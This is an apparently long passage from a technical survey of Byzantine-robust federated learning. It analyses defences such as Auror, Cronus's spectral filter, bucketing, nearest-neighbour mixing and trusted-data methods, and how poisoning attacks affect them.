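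Neither measure protects against a fully malicious server, which could forward an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment. The committee members would then complain in good faith, and their complaints would reveal the client's key. Ma and colleagues therefore claim privacy only against a server that follows the protocol, even if it colludes with some of the clients. They add that the papers on RoFL and another earlier system, ACORN-detect, claim protection against malicious servers without formally proving it.

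## The case for seeing only a reduced form of each model

Secure aggregation protects individual updates by adding them together, which also stops the server from comparing clients. Each client can instead send a separate contribution that contains much less than a full model. The server can still compare clients and exclude suspicious ones, but it has less material to search for traces of private data.

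The label "distilled knowledge" covers three different reduced forms that a client can send: a selection of its gradients, the weights of its model's last layer, and its model's predictions for a shared set of examples. The first two are parts of an ordinary update, while the predictions show how the model behaves but include none of its parameters.

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the predictions of another. Some defences use it without limiting what the server sees. In DROP, a defence from 2025, the server receives every client's full parameters before using distillation to weaken any poisoning. DROP therefore belongs with the defences that inspect updates.

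### Selected gradients in Auror

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, studied a system in which each user selects some gradients, adds random noise to them and uploads the result as "masked features". The noise is for differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single training example. The masking comes from an earlier system by Shokri and Shmatikov, and Auror adds a way to find malicious users.

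For each gradient entry, the server clusters the values from all users. If the centres of two clusters are more than a threshold $\alpha$ apart, the server marks the entry as indicative of an attack. Suppose seven users send about 0.02 for some entry and three send about 0.30. The gap is 0.28, so the entry is indicative if $\alpha$ is 0.1. The server then clusters the users by their indicative entries and treats the larger group as honest and the smaller one as suspect.

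Shen and colleagues showed that when 10% of users mislabelled their data, the trained model misread a chosen MNIST digit as another up to 99% of the time. When 10% to 30% of users were malicious, Auror found all of them, both on MNIST and on a set of German traffic signs, and accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that of a model trained without attackers.

But these attackers could only change their training data. An attacker that writes its update directly could keep every entry within $\alpha$ of the honest values, and *A Little Is Enough* later showed how much damage such small shifts can do. Auror also needs enough malicious users to form a visible cluster. The number needed and the right value of $\alpha$ both depend on the users' data, which the server cannot see.

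Auror defends by clustering, which would work equally well on full updates. Sending only selected gradients adds little protection. If clients sent 10% of the gradient for the earlier network of 1,663,370 parameters, the server would still receive 166,337 numbers from each. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) found that inference attacks still worked when participants shared only a tenth of their updates.

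### Sharing only the output layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the features from the earlier layers into one score per class. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tests a system in which clients train and send only this layer. The operator first trained an image model centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketch, such as clouds and donuts, and then froze every layer except the last. That layer has 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters, so each client sends about 1.3% of the model.

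The central model has to be good already, because clients can only change how it combines existing features. In this test, federated training barely changed accuracy. On general sketches, accuracy went from 97.7% to 97.6%. On held-out sketches from the clients, which Perifanis and Pavlidis had chosen to be hard, it rose from 89.7% to 89.9%, a difference of three images. The general figures are inflated, since about 80% of those test images had appeared in the central training set.

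Averaging remains vulnerable when clients send fewer parameters, because a Byzantine client can set the mean of 12,810 numbers to any value as easily as the mean of a million. The attackers in this test were weaker and only altered their data, adding a small white mark to 20% of their sketches and relabelling them as donuts. Under plain averaging, the final model classified 21.9% of marked sketches as donuts when three of the ten clients were malicious, and 31.3% when five were. Both figures were still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds. The frozen layers probably slowed the attack, because the model could not learn a new detector for the mark.

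The server does see each client's last layer separately, so it can use the defences from the earlier sections. FLTrust reduced the two figures to 1.8% and 4.0%. It used 1,000 root examples kept from the central training, so this design needs almost no extra work to obtain a root dataset. FLTrust gave no client a score of zero. With three attackers, it lowered their combined weight from 34% to 18% and limited the length of their updates.

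### Sharing predictions on a public dataset

The third reduction replaces parameters with predictions. Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Cronus*, describe a protocol that works as follows.

1. Each client trains its own model on its private data, without contact with the others.
2. It runs this model on a public dataset that all clients share, and sends the resulting soft labels to the server.
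3. For each public example, the server combines the clients' soft labels into one and sends it back.
4. Each client continues training on its private data and on the public examples, using the combined soft labels as the answers.
5. The clients and server repeat the process from step 2.

Suppose three hospitals' models estimate the probability of pneumonia in a public scan as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. If the server takes the mean, all three hospitals then train their models towards 0.6 on that scan. The third hospital learns something from the other two without seeing their patient data or model parameters. Each hospital also keeps its own model, since no shared model overwrites its parameters.

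Cronus is one of several such protocols. In *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026) credit the 2019 protocol FedMD with using a public dataset to let clients with different architectures learn together. DS-FL followed in 2020. The protocols differ in several ways that affect security.

| | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Labelled | Unlabelled | Unlabelled |
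| Initial training | On public data, then private data | On private data | On private data |
| What clients send | Raw class scores | Soft labels | Soft labels |
| How the server combines them | Mean | Mean, then sharpening | Mean after removing outliers |
| Model at the server | None | One trained on the combined labels | None |

Soft labels let the server limit the size of each client's contribution without cryptography. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the server can reject anything else, and one attacker among ten clients can shift the mean probability of a class by at most 0.1. The server could reject the −59 that the attacker in the first section sent to control the mean. FedMD's raw scores have no natural limit, so the server would have to impose one.

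A shift of 0.1 can still matter when the honest clients are unsure. Suppose the two classes are "cat" and "dog", and nine honest clients each give "cat" a probability of 0.55. If the tenth client sends 0, the mean falls to 0.495 and the predicted class becomes "dog".

DS-FL's sharpening can make small shifts larger. Averages over clients with different data tend to be vague, so the server pushes them towards the leading class by dividing the mean probabilities by a small number $T$, such as 0.1, and applying the softmax function:

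$$\hat p_c = \frac{\exp(\bar p_c / T)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\bar p_k / T)} .$$

Sharpening turns a mean of 0.60 for "cat" into 0.88. If one attacker among ten clients lowers the mean to 0.54, the sharpened value falls to 0.69, so the attacker's effect grows from 0.06 to 0.19.

### Why Cronus avoids sharing parameters

Chang and colleagues call parameter sharing "the most naive way of information exchange". They argue for avoiding it because the parameters have many dimensions, sharing them gives access to the model's internals, and all the models must have the same architecture.

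Their main argument is that soft labels have far fewer dimensions than model updates. The error bounds of the median, Krum and Bulyan grow with the square root of the number of values in an update. A model has hundreds of thousands of parameters or more, whereas a soft label has one value per class. The server combines the predictions for each public example separately, so it only handles vectors of 10 or 100 values.

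The second argument is that sharing predictions gives only black-box access, so others see a model's outputs but not its parameters. Chang and colleagues expect this to reduce what the server can learn, and their membership inference tests support that. They also expect it to limit poisoning. In federated averaging, an honest client replaces its parameters with whatever the server sends, and even small changes to many parameters can ruin a neural network. A Cronus client instead keeps its parameters and uses the combined predictions as extra training data. Honest clients should also agree more on predictions than on parameters, since two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

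Finally, clients can use different models. Chang and colleagues tested this on Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, with networks that had zero to three hidden layers. A group of 16 clients with four architectures reached 89.3% accuracy, while groups with a single architecture reached between 88.4% and 89.6%. Adding four clients with the weakest architecture to a group of twelve lowered the accuracy of the stronger models by at most 0.6 points. The weak models reached 78.1%, compared with 70.1% when they worked only with one another. This could help a group in which one hospital has a large computing cluster and another has an old desktop computer.

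Despite the argument about dimensions, clients that share predictions can send more data than clients that share parameters. The Purchase network has 717,924 parameters, but soft labels for 10,000 public examples in 100 classes come to a million numbers, so a Cronus client sends more per round. For the MNIST network, a Cronus client sends less, with 100,000 numbers compared with 218,058 parameters. Chang and colleagues show that clients can send less by using a random sample of the public data in each round. With 2,000 examples, accuracy on Purchase was 88.4%, compared with 89.6% for the full set.

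Communication savings are much larger for big models with few classes, but researchers rarely measure them. Freire and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of distillation in federated learning and found that 75% claimed to save communication, while only 18% reported the number of bytes.

### How the spectral filter removes outliers

Cronus uses a spectral filter to combine predictions. Attackers who shift the mean of the predictions in some direction usually also increase the spread in that direction, so the server finds the direction with the most spread and removes the clients furthest out along it.

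For one public example, let $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ be the clients' soft labels. The server computes their mean $\bar Y$ and their covariance matrix, which records how much the predictions vary in each direction. It finds the direction $v$ with the largest variance $\lambda$, which is the matrix's leading eigenvector, and scores each client by

$$s_i = \lvert v \cdot (Y_i - \bar Y) \rvert .$$

If $\lambda$ is at most 9, the server accepts the mean. Otherwise, it removes every client whose score exceeds a partly random threshold and starts again with the rest.

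The guarantee comes from a 2017 theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues. Suppose the honest predictions for an example are independent draws from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clients is malicious. With enough clients, the filter's output $\hat\mu$ satisfies

$$\lVert \hat\mu - \mu \rVert = O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}), \qquad n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\log d\right),$$

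with probability at least 9/10, where $d$ is the number of classes. The error does not grow with $d$, but the number of clients needed does.

Under the same assumption, the median has an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$. When clients share the 717,924 parameters of the Purchase network, $\sqrt d$ is about 847. When they share predictions over its 100 classes, it is 10, and for a ten-class task it is about 3. Sharing predictions therefore removes most of the $\sqrt d$ factor even with an ordinary median, and the spectral filter removes the rest. But $\sigma$ measures disagreement about parameters in one case and about probabilities in the other, so the errors aren't directly comparable.

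The filter's running time grows as $d^3$. It needs about a million operations per example with 100 classes, but more than $10^{17}$ for the parameters of the Purchase network. A server could hardly run this filter on full updates, which is part of Chang and colleagues' case for sharing predictions.

### Problems with the filter as published

The condition that $\lambda$ is at most 9 cannot be right for soft labels. The variance of probability vectors in any direction is at most 0.5, so the server would always accept the plain mean on the first try. The threshold of 9 is presumably meant for predictions that the server has already rescaled so that honest ones have a variance of at most 1, but the algorithm omits this step.

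This mistake does not affect the experiments, which used a simpler filter without the condition. The server makes two passes and, in each pass, removes a fixed share, $\varepsilon/2$, of the clients. It therefore needs to know $\varepsilon$, much as trimmed mean needs the number of attackers. The theorem covers the original filter, so it does not directly apply to the simpler one.

The simpler filter works well when attackers are few. Suppose there are two classes and 16 honest clients. Eight of them give "cat" a probability of 0.7, and the other eight give it 0.9. Four attackers send 0. The mean is 0.64, so the attackers are furthest from it, and the server removes two of them in each pass. The final mean is 0.8, the same as the honest clients' mean.

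It can fail badly when attackers make up nearly half of the clients. With 15 attackers instead of four, the mean falls to 0.41. The clients that sent 0.9 are further from the mean than the attackers are, so the first pass removes seven of them. That lowers the mean to 0.27, and the second pass removes seven more honest clients. Only two honest clients remain alongside the 15 attackers, so the result is about 0.08. Taking the median instead would have given 0.7.

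Chang and colleagues say that Cronus tolerates attackers making up as many as half of the clients, and they used 16 honest and 15 malicious clients on two of their datasets. The filter works better when honest clients are certain. If all 16 honest clients send 1, the attackers' values are slightly further from the mean, and the server removes them first. A real dataset will contain both kinds of example, so the effect on a trained model depends on how often honest clients disagree.

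### How accurate Cronus was

The experiments tested Cronus against four untargeted attacks. In the first, the attackers trained on swapped labels. The second came from *A Little Is Enough*. In the third, the attackers sent updates very far from the honest mean. The fourth, which Chang and colleagues designed against other aggregation rules, used two colluding clients in much the same way as the trick that led to Krum. The next table shows average accuracy, with the result under the worst of the four attacks in the last column. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

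| Dataset | Honest and malicious clients | Each client alone | Federated averaging, no attack | Cronus, no attack | Cronus, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32 and 31 | 87.5% | 95.9% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | 28 and 27 | 92.8% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Purchase | 16 and 15 | 76.3% | 93.3% | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 16 and 15 | 66.8% | 88.4% | 80.1% | 78.0% |

No attack lowered Cronus's accuracy by more than 2.1 points, even with almost as many attackers as honest clients. (The paper's text gives a loss of 4.8% on CIFAR10, but both of its results tables support the lower figure.) Clients under attack still did better than they would have alone. On CIFAR10, a single attacker reduced the accuracy of federated averaging to 11.3%, and 15 attackers reduced that of the median to 15.1%.

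When nobody attacks, Cronus is less accurate than federated averaging. On CIFAR10, federated averaging improved accuracy over separate training by 21.6 points and Cronus by 13.3, so Cronus kept about 62% of the benefit of collaboration. It kept 78% on Purchase and only 43% on SVHN. An operator who expects few attackers may reasonably find this loss too large.

On CIFAR10, Bulyan reached 89.0% accuracy without an attack, nine points above Cronus, and 75.6% under the worst attack, only slightly below Cronus. But Chang and colleagues tested each rule against the largest number of attackers it is claimed to tolerate, which for Bulyan was four among 20 clients. On SVHN, Bulyan fell to 15.5%.

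These comparisons change both what the clients send and how the server combines it, so they don't show how well a plain mean or median of soft labels would have done. Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2021), in a shorter workshop version of *Cronus*, say that the method is compatible with any robust aggregation rule, so testing the mean or median would have been natural. The example with 15 attackers suggests that the median might sometimes do better than the filter.

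The attacks were also existing ones against parameter sharing or ordinary training, and none was designed to exploit the filter. Other researchers have since developed attacks specifically for shared predictions. Finally, the tests of different clients varied the clients' architectures but not the distribution of their data.

### How many clients the guarantee needs

The theorem requires on the order of $(d/\varepsilon)\log d$ clients. The constant is unknown, but setting it to 1 and using natural logarithms gives a rough estimate.

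| Classes | 10% attackers | 20% attackers | 48% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 115 | 48 |
| 100 | 4,600 | 2,300 | 960 |
| 10,000 | 920,000 | 460,000 | 190,000 |

The theorem requires more clients when there are fewer attackers, because its error bound shrinks with $\varepsilon$, and a more accurate estimate of the mean takes more samples.

By this estimate, the SVHN test, with 63 clients, and the MNIST test, with 55, had enough. The CIFAR10 test had 31, about two thirds of the required number. The Purchase test also had 31, but with 100 classes it would have needed about 30 times as many. Cronus still did well on Purchase, so the theorem does not explain its performance there.

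Chang and colleagues correctly show that sharing predictions requires far fewer clients than sharing parameters, but their figures seem too high. They report a ratio of 275,000 for Purchase, whereas their formula and the network they describe give about 21,000. For MNIST, they report 330,000, and the formula gives about 116,000. The formula also doesn't support their claim that the guarantees are tight even for about a dozen participants.

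Another weakness is that the theorem covers one public example at a time and allows a 10% chance of failure on each. With 10,000 examples, the server could miss the promised accuracy on about 1,000 of them in every round without contradicting the theorem. An operator could reduce this probability by adding clients, but would need a stronger version of the theorem to calculate how many.

The last row of the table matters for language models, which treat every word in their vocabulary as a class. With the 10,000-word vocabulary that Khan and colleagues used to test next-word prediction, the guarantee would need hundreds of thousands of clients, and the filter would need about $10^{12}$ operations for each prediction. Cronus is therefore much better suited to tasks with few classes, such as sorting scans into a handful of diagnoses, than to predicting words on a phone keyboard.

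### Whether the server really has no data

Khan and colleagues classify Cronus as a defence with no knowledge of data, although it needs a public dataset to run. The classification is defensible if it refers only to the server. To combine predictions, the server needs to know which ones belong to the same example, but it doesn't need the example or its correct label. The clients could hold the public dataset and send numbered lists of probabilities. DS-FL's server does need the public examples, because it trains a model on them.

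But the classification doesn't show how much outside data the system needs. FLTrust used 100 labelled examples, while Cronus used 10,000 unlabelled ones, four times as many images as each client had in the CIFAR10 test. An operator that supplies the public dataset could also label a hundred of the examples to get a root dataset. An organisation that can run Cronus may therefore also be able to run a defence that needs partial knowledge of data.

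Chang and colleagues argue in the workshop version that unlabelled public data is "abundant". This is true of street photographs, but Freire and colleagues say no suitable public dataset exists for rare diseases, industrial faults or private network traffic. They add that a dataset may be legal to share in one country but not in another, and that a general-purpose dataset may differ too much from the clients' data to be useful.

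The Cronus experiments avoided this last problem by taking the public and private examples from the same collections. FLTrust's main experiments similarly matched their root dataset to the clients' data. If the public images were of something else, clients could still exchange predictions about them, but those predictions might carry little information about the task. Only 16% of the studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed explicitly addressed public or synthetic data that differs from the clients' own.

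Many researchers now generate the shared examples instead. In the review, 77% of the studies used generated, synthetic or mixed data, and 20% used only public data. Freire and colleagues conclude that the field is moving decisively away from public datasets. They probably overestimate the trend, because they searched only for abstracts containing a term such as "synthetic data", "GAN" or "proxy", which favours studies that generate their data.

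Generating examples can also change what the server knows. One method, deep inversion, starts from random noise and adjusts it until it matches statistics stored inside a trained model. To do this with a client's model, the server needs the model's internal values, which Cronus was designed to keep from it. Clients can generate the examples themselves, but a generator trained on private data may memorise some of that data, which the shared examples could then reveal to everyone.

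## Telling an unusual honest client from an attacker

A server that compares clients, whether they send full updates or only predictions, must decide how to treat the few that differ from the rest. These may be attackers or honest clients with unusual data. Sometimes nothing the clients send can show which they are, and this is the main reason for a server to hold trusted data.

### Two situations that look the same

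Suppose eight clients each send the number 0 and two each send 10. If all ten are honest, the right result is the mean of all ten numbers, 2. If the two are attackers, the right result is the mean of the other eight, 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same output in both. An output of 1 is wrong by 1 in both cases, and any other output is wrong by more than 1 in one of them.

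A more sophisticated rule cannot avoid this error. Watching the clients for longer does not help if the attackers behave consistently, for instance by training normally on invented data. FLDetector, which flags clients that depart from their own past behaviour, would not flag them.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a similar limit for a whole training run. Let $G$ be the set of honest clients, $f_i$ the loss on client $i$'s data and $f$ the mean of the honest clients' losses. They measure heterogeneity by a number $\zeta^2$ that limits how far honest gradients lie from their mean:

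$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\lVert \nabla f_i(w) - \nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \le \zeta^2 .$$

If a fraction $\delta$ of clients may be malicious, then for every training algorithm there are clients for which the final model $\hat w$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat w)\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4} .$$

The gradient is zero at the best model, so the algorithm never reaches it. In the ten-client example, the numbers have a variance of 16 and $\delta$ is 0.2, so the formula gives a squared error of at least 0.8. The exact value is 1.

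The proof again uses two cases. In one, everyone is honest, and a fraction $\delta$ of clients have the loss $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2 - \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt\delta}w$ while the rest have $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2$. The best model is then $\zeta\sqrt\delta/\mu$. In the other, the unusual clients are attackers who act as if they had that loss, and the best model is 0. (The paper also gives a lower bound of $\delta\zeta^2/(4\mu)$ on the excess loss. Its own construction supports only half of that, which does not affect the conclusion.)

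Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that a large neural network may avoid this limit by fitting every client's data at once. All honest gradients would then shrink to zero together, making attackers easier to spot. They prove convergence to an optimum if honest gradients typically differ from their mean by at most $B$ times the mean's length, with $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ depends on the aggregation rule. This condition is strict. The smallest $c$ that their proof gives for the geometric median is 16, so with 10% attackers $B$ must be below about 0.1. They reply that one can always choose a smaller $B$ and a larger $\zeta$, but that brings back the error of order $\delta\zeta^2$. A model also cannot fit every client's data if two people would finish the same phrase differently.

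### Robust rules that fail without an attacker

If 51 honest clients send 1 and 50 send −1, the mean is about 0.01, but the median and Krum both return 1. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem when they trained on MNIST with 20 honest clients, no attackers and some digits much rarer than others. Models trained with Krum, the median or the geometric median learned only the two or three most common digits.

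Karimireddy and colleagues then designed the mimic attack to exploit this weakness. Every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence. They argue that the server cannot filter out the copies because they look exactly like honest updates. The server could easily notice identical updates, but the attackers could add a little noise to each.

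The next table shows accuracy on MNIST when each client has different data. The mimic test had 25 clients, five of them malicious. The third and last columns include bucketing, a remedy that the next subsection explains.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
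| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$ at the mean, shortens each client's difference from $v$ to length at most $\tau$, and adds the average of these differences to $v$. It does so well here because it keeps every client's contribution. But the right $\tau$ depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server does not know. The mean did about as well as centred clipping without attackers and slightly better under the mimic attack, but it has no protection against a client that sends an enormous update.

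### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing averages clients' updates in small random groups before the server applies a robust rule such as the median. Suppose ten clients are all honest, and six send 1 while four send −1. The mean is 0.2 and the median is 1, so using the median gives an error of 0.8. If the server pairs the clients at random and takes the median of the five pair averages, it gets 0 about 95% of the time, which reduces the error to 0.2.

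With groups of $s$ clients, the variance among honest inputs falls by a factor of $s$, but the share of inputs that contain an attacker can rise by the same factor. With 25 clients, five of them attackers, pairing them can raise that share from 20% to 38%. The small groups used with secure aggregation have the same drawback.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) avoids the randomness with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. With the same ten clients and $f = 2$, each 1 becomes 0.5, the average of six 1s and two −1s, and each −1 becomes 0. The median of the new values is 0.5, so the error falls from 0.8 to 0.3 every time.

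To compare rules, Allouah and colleagues define a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. A rule $F$ has coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients with mean $\bar x_S$,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert x_i - \bar x_S\rVert^2 .$$

The condition covers every such set because any of them might be the honest clients. It has been proved that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, and the example with eight 0s and two 10s shows why. The eight 0s might be the honest set, and their variance is zero, so the rule must output exactly 0. But the honest set might instead be the two 10s and six of the 0s, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 18.75. The squared error is then 6.25, a third of the variance, so $\kappa$ must be at least a third, which is $f/(n-2f)$ for $n=10$ and $f=2$.

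Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. But the constant is large enough that the bound guarantees an improvement only if fewer than one client in nine is malicious. In the paper's main experiment, four in 17 were malicious, so the experiment is better evidence about practical use than the theorem. It tested five attacks on MNIST, with very different data at each client, and the table gives accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage.

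| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Mixing clearly helps, and it works better here than bucketing, which made the geometric median worse. But accuracy without attackers was 98%, so the attacks still lowered it by 19 to 28 points on an easy task. The figures are also each method's highest accuracy at any point in training, and an operator could identify that point only with a good test set. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) use the same worst-attack measure in *ByzFL*, their software for testing defences, because rules that resist one attack often fail against another.

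Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, instead let the server learn how much weight each client deserves. They object that most defences give all remaining clients equal weight after removing suspects, even if some classes of data are now scarce. Their server chooses the model $\theta$ and the weights $w_i$ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i f_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1, \quad 0 \le w_i \le t, \quad \text{at most } s \text{ nonzero weights}.$$

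Parsa and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of attackers, and report better accuracy than existing defences, especially when clients are very different and there are many attackers. But the server has no data of its own, so it relies on the loss each client reports and gives more weight to clients that report a lower loss. An attacker can report zero, while an honest client with unusual data may truthfully report a high loss, so the server still cannot tell the two apart.

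### When attackers can only change labels

The mean does better still if attackers cannot write their updates directly. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers clients that follow the protocol exactly but train on false labels. Its example is an email system where some users mark spam as legitimate mail but cannot alter the software that trains the filter.

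False labels can change a gradient by only a limited amount. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient for class $j$ on an example $x$ is $(p_j - y_j)\,x$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability and $y_j$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Changing the label changes two of the $y_j$ by 1, so the gradient moves by $\sqrt 2$ times the length of $x$. Let $A$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest mean. If a fraction $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, they shift the overall mean by at most $\delta A$.

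A robust rule can do worse than the plain mean by ignoring honest clients. Suppose five honest clients send 1, three honest clients send −1, and two poisoned clients send 1. The honest mean is 0.25 and the overall mean is 0.4, an error of 0.15. Trimmed mean gives 0.67 if it drops two values at each end, and the median and Krum give 1. Peng and colleagues prove that when honest clients differ enough, no rule can improve on the mean's error by more than a constant factor, whatever the fraction of poisoned clients. Their experiments, with up to 10% of clients poisoned, support this.

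A bounded error can still be large. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes an attacker that only changes labels. In each round, it finds the wrong label for each of its examples that would turn the combined gradient furthest from the honest direction, then changes the labels with the greatest effect. Changing 5% of all labels was enough to lower accuracy substantially or make training unstable. The attack also worked against the median and trimmed mean, where it did almost as much damage as the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

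El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker sees all gradients and the current model, which a user mislabelling email would not. Their result implies that an operator should not choose the mean just because attackers can only change labels. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues, who compare the mean with other rules but do not claim that it is safe. The choice of rule also depends on whether clients can tamper with their software. A managed email system may be able to prevent tampering, whereas a hospital with full control of its own computers could send anything.

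### When attackers are the majority

Heterogeneity causes no unavoidable error if the honest clients are in the majority and all send the same update. Without an honest majority, some error is unavoidable even when the honest clients agree perfectly. Suppose five clients send 0 and the other five send 10. Either group could be the honest one, so any output is wrong by at least 5 in one of the two cases. If the attackers send a million instead of 10, the unavoidable error grows to half a million. Allouah and colleagues therefore require that fewer than half the clients be attackers ($f < n/2$), and no rule that only compares clients can avoid that condition.

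The server can still narrow down the possibilities. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study datasets in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the points is genuine. If $\alpha$ is a quarter, the attackers can imitate three other groups of the same size, which leaves four plausible answers. Charikar and colleagues give an algorithm that returns a list of about $1/\alpha$ candidate means. If the genuine points have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, at least one candidate lies within a distance of order

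$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

of the true mean. They call this list-decodable learning. It needs at least $d/\alpha$ points for $d$ parameters, so if each client's update is one point, the earlier network of 1,663,370 parameters would need about four million clients when 60% are malicious.

### How a few trusted examples break the tie

The server must still choose one model from the list of candidates. For this, Charikar and colleagues propose semi-verified learning, in which the server also has a few data points known to be genuine. It uses the untrusted data to make the list and the trusted points to choose from it. They expect that on the order of $\log m$ trusted points are enough to choose among $m$ candidates.

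In the example with five 0s and five 10s, suppose trusted examples vary around the honest value with a standard deviation of 10. The server averages them and picks whichever of 0 and 10 is nearer to the average. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the server chooses wrongly 31% of the time with one example, 16% with four and 2% with 16. If the attackers send 1 instead of 10, the server needs 1,600 examples to reduce its error rate to 2%, but a wrong choice then does much less harm.

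The number of parameters hardly matters when the server uses trusted examples to choose between two candidates. In a million dimensions, the mean of 100 trusted examples is typically about 100 standard deviations from the truth, too far to be useful as an estimate by itself. But the server only needs to estimate where the truth lies along the line between the two candidates, and the typical error in that direction is a tenth of a standard deviation. Although FLTrust does not build a list of candidates, this may explain better than its own theorem why 100 root examples can be enough.

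Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, make the estimate more precise for data from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true mean, they need a longer list, of length $L$, and $k$ trusted points, where

$$L = \exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right), \qquad k = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\log L}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

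Neither formula contains the number of parameters. With 60% false data, an error of 0.5 and all unknown constants set to 1, about 13 trusted points are enough. Using trusted data alone would require about four million points for a model with a million parameters. But the method also needs more than $e^L$ untrusted points, which in this case is about three trillion. The theorem shows that very little trusted data can be enough in principle, but it doesn't give an operator a usable method.

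### When trusted examples do not help

The trusted points in these theorems come from the same distribution as the honest data. Suppose the eight clients that send 0 are general hospitals, and the two that send 10 are either children's hospitals or attackers. If the server's trusted scans all come from adults, its own update will be close to 0 in both cases. The server cannot tell which case is true however many adult scans it collects, so the error of at least 1 remains.

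If the operator could pick honest clients at random and verify their data, it would need 14 of them for a 95% chance of including one from a group that makes up 20% of honest clients, and about 150 for a group that makes up 2%. A root dataset of 100 images from one source is closer to a sample of one client than to a sample of 100, because the images share whatever is unusual about that source. This is a more serious limitation than the dataset's small size.

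*FedGuard* (2025) describes a 2022 method, DiverseFL, that addresses this by collecting a few representative examples from each client in advance. The server keeps them in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor, and uses them to guide training. It could then check a children's hospital's updates against children's scans. But a malicious client could supply false examples that match its later updates, so someone would have to verify the examples. Clients would also have to share some raw data, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

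The loss-based filter that Mai and colleagues used can also reduce accuracy when most clients are honest. With 30% malicious clients and very different client datasets, the geometric median alone reached 81% accuracy on EMNIST. Adding the filter, without training on the server's data, lowered this to 67%. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. Mai and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter removing honest clients that the geometric median could have used.

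### Tests with a malicious majority

Experiments confirm that trusted data can overcome a malicious majority when clients are similar. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a defence that uses trusted images, with 60% of clients training on swapped labels. With 1,500 trusted images, federated training reached 91% accuracy, compared with 61% for training on those images alone. With 100, it reached 89%, compared with at most 29% for the images alone. The model therefore learned mostly from the clients, and the trusted images mainly identified which clients to trust, broadly in line with the theory. Changing the appearance of the trusted images slowed training but did not stop it.

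However, all clients in that test had data from the same distribution, so the server never had to recognise an unusual honest client. The attackers also used only a simple attack, swapping labels.

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) go further in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, claiming that a trusted server and one honest client are enough. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and a trusted client could temporarily take over its role and provide the data. They prove that the final model's distance from the optimum is bounded, not that the model reaches the optimum. They also report much better results than the mean, trimmed mean, median, Krum and Multi-Krum. Beating these rules when most clients are malicious is a weak test, because none of them uses trusted data and a malicious majority can defeat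 them all.

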